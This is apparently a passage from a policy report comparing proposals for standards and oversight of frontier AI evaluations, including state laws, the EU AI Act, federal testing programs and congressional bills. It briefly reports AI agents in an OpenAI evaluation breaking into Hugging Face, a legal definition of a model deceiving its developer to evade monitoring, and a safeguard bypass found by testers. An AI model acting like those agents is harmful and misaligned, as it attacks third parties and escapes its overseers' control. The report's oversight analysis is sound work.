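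Virginia's law, in the General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), directs a legislative commission to study whether a framework for verification organizations is feasible, but puts no duty on developers or auditors. The commission must look at existing standards, practices in other states and the likely cost, according to the General Assembly's listing of the study. A budget amendment, *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), provided $25,000 for the work. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an overview by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, groups Virginia with California and Illinois, but only the other two have enacted rules for audits.

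### The European duty to evaluate

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates evaluation more directly. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of such models must evaluate them with standardized, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Providers of models on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply.

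The act therefore requires standardized protocols while the standards bodies are still working on them. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, supplies some of the missing detail. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, and to a serious effort at elicitation. A provider that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way. The code is thus influential without being compulsory, much as the Standards are in an American court.

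The European Commission can also obtain access to a model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so. None of the American state laws described here gives a state that power. Under the act as adopted, the Commission could start fining providers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million, a hundred times Illinois's maximum for a repeat violation.

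### Federal testing by agreement

The federal government has expanded its own testing of AI models but has not made it compulsory. In June 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 set up a classified process for measuring whether AI models have advanced abilities in hacking and other cyber operations. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a small group of national security officials develops the benchmarks, and a model that reaches the secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model." The government then asks participating developers for access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners," which include companies running critical infrastructure.

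The order directs federal agencies but lets developers choose whether to take part. It gives the government a chance to find a model's dangerous abilities before release only if the developer cooperates.

The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that no outside expert can catch a mistake, and recommends using federally funded research centers as independent assessors. The hacking tasks may have to stay secret, but officials could still explain how they chose the threshold and how large the error is. A test developer that withheld this information from everyone outside the program would fall well short of the Standards.

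The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body within NIST, also tests models in partnership with their developers. OpenAI says its work with CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, which covered dangerous capabilities and safeguards against biological misuse, led to concrete improvements to its systems. Government testers can bring knowledge that a company lacks, especially about weapons, but in a partnership they get only the access the company agrees to.

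### Lawsuits and subpoenas before agreed standards

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rules about the accuracy of scores would not have prevented this. The Standards protect test takers and keep questions secure, but they were written for exams in which nobody had reason to worry that a test taker would attack another organization.

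SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, which developers must report within 15 days. Three involve death, physical injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs during an evaluation designed to elicit it. That exception probably wouldn't apply to an ordinary hacking evaluation, but a break-in that hurt nobody would count only if it met the rest of the definition. Illinois has copied the definition and shortened the deadline to 72 hours. *Trust but Verify* lists better reporting of serious incidents among the things California still has to achieve.

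California sued OpenAI anyway on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A court may have to decide what precautions a careful company would have taken when running such an evaluation.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had already begun its own investigation. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic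 execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Because the FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, it can investigate what a company told its customers about safety without waiting for Congress to pass an AI law.

General law played the same role in testing, where Title VII forced employers to produce validity studies that the profession had never been able to require. But the profession had been publishing standards for 21 years when the Supreme Court examined Albemarle's tests in 1975, so the justices could cite them.

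The Standards helped to shape the decisions in the hiring cases, but a judge in the OpenAI case has no comparable book. Experts could cite NIST's drafts, guidance from international testers or OpenAI's own advice to evaluators, but much of this material is recent and concerns how to measure a model rather than how to contain it. The court may rely heavily on the company's own promises, or on whichever expert seems more convincing. Its decision could then shape the standards for AI evaluations.

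The investigations may still produce evidence that nobody else can get. CAISI depends on companies' consent, but a court can order a company to comply with a valid subpoena. The first audits under the Illinois law are not due until 2028, and until then lawsuits and subpoenas are among the few ways American officials can obtain a developer's internal test records without its agreement.

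## Whether a standards body for frontier AI evaluations is feasible

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organization, which means the industry pays for it and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. FINRA also licenses people who work in the securities business, a power that AERA, APA and NCME have never had over people who build or use tests.

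Under the plan described in Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), the body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. It would also develop the assessment protocols and work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on tests related to national security. At first, companies would voluntarily share a model up to 30 days before release and work with the body to fix any problems. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, review would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work. The article's three authors include a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and a former chief AI advisor at NIST.

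Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, describes the proposal as a FINRA for AI that would report to a Treasury official.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and assign them to companies. Currently, a developer that wants an outside assessment chooses its own assessor.

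Members of Congress have proposed three bills on the subject. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), and Trahan has since revised it. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

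The table compares the six designs. A dash marks a detail that published accounts do not specify. The details of FRONTIER come mainly from the July version.

| Design | Who writes the standards | Who pays | Who must submit | Who tests | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's proposal | The new standards body | AI companies, if it follows FINRA | Nobody at first, later any company releasing a frontier model in the US | The body, federal agencies, national laboratories and outside auditors | None at first, later no US release |
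| Treasury plan | A FINRA-style body under a Treasury official | AI companies, if it follows FINRA | – | – | – |
| Evaluation clearinghouse | The clearinghouse sets minimum standards for auditors | AI companies, through opt-in fees | – | Accredited auditors assigned by the clearinghouse | – |
| SAFE AI Act | The federal government | – | Frontier developers, before internal or public use | Government evaluators inside the companies | Blocked release, civil penalties, liability for harm to third parties |
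| MONITOR Act | The Commerce regulator | – | Developers of advanced models | Independent verification organizations | No release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Verifiers propose their methods and a Commerce official approves them | The largest developers hire the verifiers | The largest developers | Licensed independent verification organizations | Up to $1 million a day per violation, and emergency suspension |

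### Finding enough independent experts

The current Joint Committee has 16 members, chosen from nearly 200 nominees. A committee to write standards for AI evaluations could be just as small, and universities, government institutes and independent evaluators could probably fill it. Testing every frontier model would take far more people. The Council on Foreign Relations piece calls people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way the scarcest resource, because they increasingly work for private companies.

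The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make the shortage of qualified people harder to avoid. Its July text requires an organization that applies for a license to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry and list its staff's technical qualifications, but many of the best-qualified people will have worked for the companies they would have to judge. The bill lets verifiers subcontract specialized work, which would help a small organization that lacks, for example, an expert on biological weapons.

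A verifier would also have very few possible customers. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis of the July bill, puts the number at roughly five. A verifier that offended one of them could lose a fifth of its market. The bill partly offsets this pressure to be lenient. A verifier would lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix. Organizations that accredit licensing and certification exams face no comparable penalty for leniency. But a verifier could protect itself from the penalty by listing every weakness it could think of, which would make its reports less useful.

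The SAFE AI Act would rely on government evaluators instead. They would have no customers to lose, but the government would have to compete with the companies they test to recruit them. Hassabis's body could draw on industry staff more easily than the other designs could, but this would reduce its independence more.

### Industry money and industry capture

Book sales paid for revisions of the Standards without industry money, but they brought in far too little to pay for tests of frontier models. FINRA's member fees provide a larger and steadier income, but they expose FINRA to pressure from the companies that pay them.

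A Council on Foreign Relations article compares an evaluator paid by AI companies with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies whose debt they rated. FINRA tries to limit this problem by requiring its board to have more public members than industry members. The article reports a continuing worry that public members can acquire conflicts of interest too.

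A coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Public Citizen objects to letting companies set the rules at all. In a September letter to the Senate, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), the coalition asked for mandatory, independent audits and binding standards set by the government.

The coalition could point to a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic agreed to revise the draft after the criticism, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Companies are entitled to propose legislation, and lawmakers can reject it, but a company with a seat on a standards body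 could weaken the rules more directly, and the public might never see the draft. Gordon Allport had a passage criticizing his questionnaire removed in this way in the 1950s.

The best reply to the capture objection is to fund each function separately. The Council on Foreign Relations proposal divides the work into specifications, infrastructure and evaluation. Specifications define what "safe" and "tested" mean, and only neutral, non-industry funders should pay for them. AI companies could pay for shared infrastructure, such as testing software that every evaluator can use, through an engineering body like MLCommons. Evaluation would have separate finances.

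Under this plan, a company could help pay for the software that runs the 200 hacking tasks in the earlier example without having a say in whether 65% is a sensible threshold. The clearinghouse could pay for the testing itself from fees that companies put into a common system. It would also assign the auditors, so an auditor would have less reason to please a particular client. But the fees are optional, and a company that expected a bad audit might decline to join, much as Dutch publishers can withhold a weak test from COTAN.

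A standards body needs a neutral source of funding. Foundation grants supported the National Board on Educational Testing and Public Policy for a few years but gave it no permanent income. Government funding would make the body dependent on the administration in power. Gadinis argues that since the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. The history of hiring tests supports this concern, because a change of administration led the EEOC to plan to withdraw guidelines that had stood since 1978.

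Gadinis prefers international accounting standards as a model. The accounting profession set up a committee to write them in 1973, and it operated as a club for about a quarter of a century. The SEC refused to recognize the committee's rules until the committee changed. In 2001 it became a board independent of the industry that funded it, with full-time members who gave up their ties to accounting firms and took salaries from a foundation they didn't control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over appointments to the board, but not over its rules. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

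This is good evidence that industry money and independent rule-writing can coexist. But separating the board from its industry took 28 years, and it happened because a regulator had something the board wanted. Even a board with neutral funding would depend on company staff for much of its technical knowledge, as the Joint Committee depends on people from testing firms.

### Keeping up with the models

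The last three editions of the Standards appeared 11, 14 and 15 years after their predecessors, but AI benchmarks can become obsolete in months. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) introduced a reasoning test made of interactive environments, all of which people could solve. The best models scored under 1% at the time. Eight months later, in November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to ARC Prize's results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

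OpenAI's model scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for the company's models. A standard that specified the benchmark but not the setup would have let a developer report either figure.

The comparison is partly unfair to the Standards, because the rules for interpreting the benchmark's scores remained valid after the benchmark went out of date. Specialists still use the 1950s idea of construct validity, and evaluators will need to report sampling error however capable models become. An AI standards body could therefore publish a stable core text with technical annexes that it updates quickly.

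The core of the standard might require evaluators to state the claim a score supports, report the interval around the score, describe how they elicited the model's performance, and disclose whether the score was still rising at the largest computing budget. This core could stay in force for years. Annexes would name suitable tasks, minimum budgets and known ways of cheating, and each could expire after six months unless a standing panel renewed it. COTAN similarly downgrades tests whose reference scores are more than 20 years old.

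FRONTIER has some of this structure. Under the July text, the Commerce Department would have to review its rules for companies' safety frameworks at least once a year. Each verifier would have to explain how its benchmarks and methods would keep pace with new models, and it would lose its license if they became obsolete. The first rules would be due within 180 days of enactment. Even 180 days is about three quarters of the time it took for ARC-AGI-3 to go from nearly impossible to solved. Later changes to the rules would also have to go through public notice and comment.

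A small panel that can amend annexes quickly could change something important before outsiders notice. Suppose the 65% threshold for stronger safeguards were in an annex, and a model scored 72%. The panel could release the developer from its obligation by raising the threshold to 75%, without changing the core text. Thresholds that trigger a legal duty should therefore go through full public comment. The panel could still change the tasks and budgets quickly, provided it published its reasons.

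A regulation that incorporated the annexes by reference could stay tied to an old version, as the student aid rule is to the 1999 edition. Congress could avoid this by referring to current standards, or by letting an agency adopt each annex through a faster procedure.

### Access to models and the problem of secrecy

No outside evaluator can rely on getting access to a frontier model today. Companies grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under nondisclosure agreements, according to a Council on Foreign Relations publication. Such access can still produce useful work. METR, an independent evaluator, had a month in spring 2026 with unreleased models at four companies, according to Gadinis. The UK's AI Security Institute found a general way around GPT-5.5's safeguards before release and published the result.

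Hassabis's plan would start with the same voluntary access. Thirty days is long enough to run many automated tests, but probably too short to design new ones and gather evidence that they are valid. The body would have to prepare its tests before receiving a model, without knowing exactly what the model could do.

A review before public release can also come too late. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in an evaluation inside OpenAI. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Such evaluators might not have prevented an accident during a test, but they would have been better placed to examine the containment and report what happened. Schiff had argued for independent monitors inside AI companies in a September piece, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit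 on its Hands* (2026), but his MONITOR Act relies on outside verification organizations.

The July version of FRONTIER would have let verifiers see unredacted materials, records and assessments at any time, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. But the bill defines an assessment as a review of the developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and mitigation, so a verifier could do much of the work from documents without rerunning the company's tests.

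National security concerns make it harder to share access to models. The Council on Foreign Relations paper warns that a body with early access to every leading company's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Its findings, such as a working method of attacking power grids, might also be dangerous. If intelligence agencies took control of the body to protect this information, outsiders could no longer tell whether it was doing its job. If the body avoided sensitive subjects, the government might learn about a dangerous ability from an adversary.

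Secrecy has already caused a political dispute. In August, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators criticized the administration's standards for judging a model's national security risk as opaque (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). In their letter, they asked which agencies and officials made the decisions, what legal authority they had, and whether independent experts could take part.

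A standards body could keep the hacking tasks secret but publish how many there were, how experts chose them, the interval around each score and who set the threshold, since none of this would help an attacker. Reviewers with security clearances could check the tasks. They would catch fewer mistakes than the public would (a parent uncovered the scoring error in Minnesota by asking to see an exam), but that loss is worth accepting for tasks about weapons.

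### What happens after a bad result

The Standards gained much of their influence when someone outside the profession attached consequences to them. Hassabis's plan and the three bills would all eventually do the same for AI evaluations, but they differ in who has to prove what.

Suppose a model passes 60% of the hacking tasks, with an interval of about 53% to 67%, which includes the 65% threshold. Under MONITOR, a developer needs approval before release, so the government could withhold approval until the developer produced better evidence. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the model could stay on the market. The Commerce Secretary could suspend it only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding.

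A licensing system is therefore stricter when the evidence is inconclusive, which it often will be. COTAN likewise rates a test insufficient when evidence is missing, until the developer shows otherwise. This approach has a greater downside for AI, because an insufficient rating leaves a Dutch test on sale, while refusing a license would keep a possibly harmless model from everyone.

FRONTIER's fines would matter more to a smaller company. A developer that just met the threshold of $5 billion in revenue over three years would earn about $4.6 million a day, so a $1 million daily penalty would take 22% of its revenue. For a company earning ten times as much, it would take about 2%. Violating an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation would be a crime.

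The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise civil penalties and emergency powers in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim and colleagues report that the act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which could give a company hacked by an AI agent a clearer basis for a claim. Lawsuits by people with something at stake did more than any professional body to make employers study their hiring tests, but most AI proposals don't provide for similar lawsuits.

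The bill would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities and require human oversight of the company's research. No testing standard has ever had consequences that large, so the measurements behind such an order would need to be unusually good.

### Whether standards would be premature

Critics can argue that AI evaluation is too immature for binding standards. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal framework relies on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. The Council on Foreign Relations proposal for a standards body also states that frontier assessment has no settled science. Companies often report results without uncertainty estimates, and a certificate is weak evidence about a system that has changed since it was issued.

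The 1954 committee on test standards also worried that it was too early to set standards. It went ahead by telling developers what evidence to report, but not which tests to use. An AI standards body could do the same now. For example, it could tell developers to report standard errors, which they can calculate without any new discoveries about AI.

The objection is much stronger against a pass-or-fail decision. A license under MONITOR would work like the seal of approval that Cronbach's committee rejected, and it would cover uses that nobody had thought of during the evaluation. FRONTIER has a related difficulty because its verifiers must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A testing expert can estimate how often a model completes a hacking task, but has no special authority to decide how many deaths would outweigh the benefits of faster medical research.

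Governments still have to make such decisions before the science is settled, just as a state has to use an imperfect exam to decide who may wire houses. The objection that standards are premature is a good reason to let elected officials or their appointees choose the threshold openly, and to require evaluators to report how uncertain the score is. But it is a weak argument against having any rules, because developers already release models based on the same uncertain scores.

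In 2026, Abdu and Jacobs criticized borrowing the language of standards. Calling a document a standard can give it more authority than it has earned. If a few companies agreed on a testing method in a month and called it a standard, a judge or a customer might wrongly assume that it had gone through public comment, as the Standards do. A new body could reduce the risk by publishing who wrote each rule, who objected and what evidence supports it, and by calling untested methods provisional. It would also have to cover more than the risks that companies and security agencies care about. The Council on Foreign Relations piece doubts that the public would trust a body that ignored jobs, privacy and inequality, or that allies would accept an American, industry-funded one as an international authority.

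### What could start now and what needs Congress

A committee could write the core text without a new law. NIST's drafts, the international network's guidance and OpenAI's playbook already cover much of the material, and the Appia Foundation is working on criteria for assessors. The committee could combine these and add what they lack, such as a requirement to report the interval around every score. Foundations or universities could pay for a first edition. AI companies could fund shared testing software immediately, and those willing to give up choosing their own auditor could let a neutral organization choose.

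Government buyers could help enforce a standard. A federal agency could refuse to buy a model without an evaluation that met the core text, as the Dutch defense ministry did with psychological tests. This would influence only companies that want federal contracts. The White House is also acting without waiting for a bill. Its SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. The auditors will start work before there is agreement on what they should check.

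Guaranteed access needs legislation, because a company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement just when a model looks dangerous. Legislation is also needed for a reliable power to block a release, fines for refusing an evaluation, compulsory fees and any new liability to third parties. The executive branch can press companies to cooperate, but the senators' August letter shows how unclear its authority is. The July version of FRONTIER would have settled the question for imminent catastrophic risks by making the bill's emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on those grounds.

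Congress has so far proposed such powers but not enacted them. A bill from September 2025 would have required the Energy Department to set up a testing program within 90 days, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that the bill would have banned the release of covered models that did not comply, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Two weeks later the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

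Sponsors of the newer bills will probably have to reintroduce them, because the current Congress ends in early January 2027 and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three and the only one with formal support from both parties, but they criticize its timetable. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, while most other measures would take effect after 18 months. Even if the next Congress passed the bill on its first day, those measures would not begin until July 2028, six months after Illinois's first audit requirements.

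Passing a law would not be enough to establish a standards body. Congress created a council to certify state school tests in 1994, but President Clinton never appointed its members. A new AI body would need its first standards, some of its staff, and a source of money within months of the law's passage. If a core text of standards were written now, the body could enforce it upon opening, and auditors and courts could use it even if Congress did nothing.
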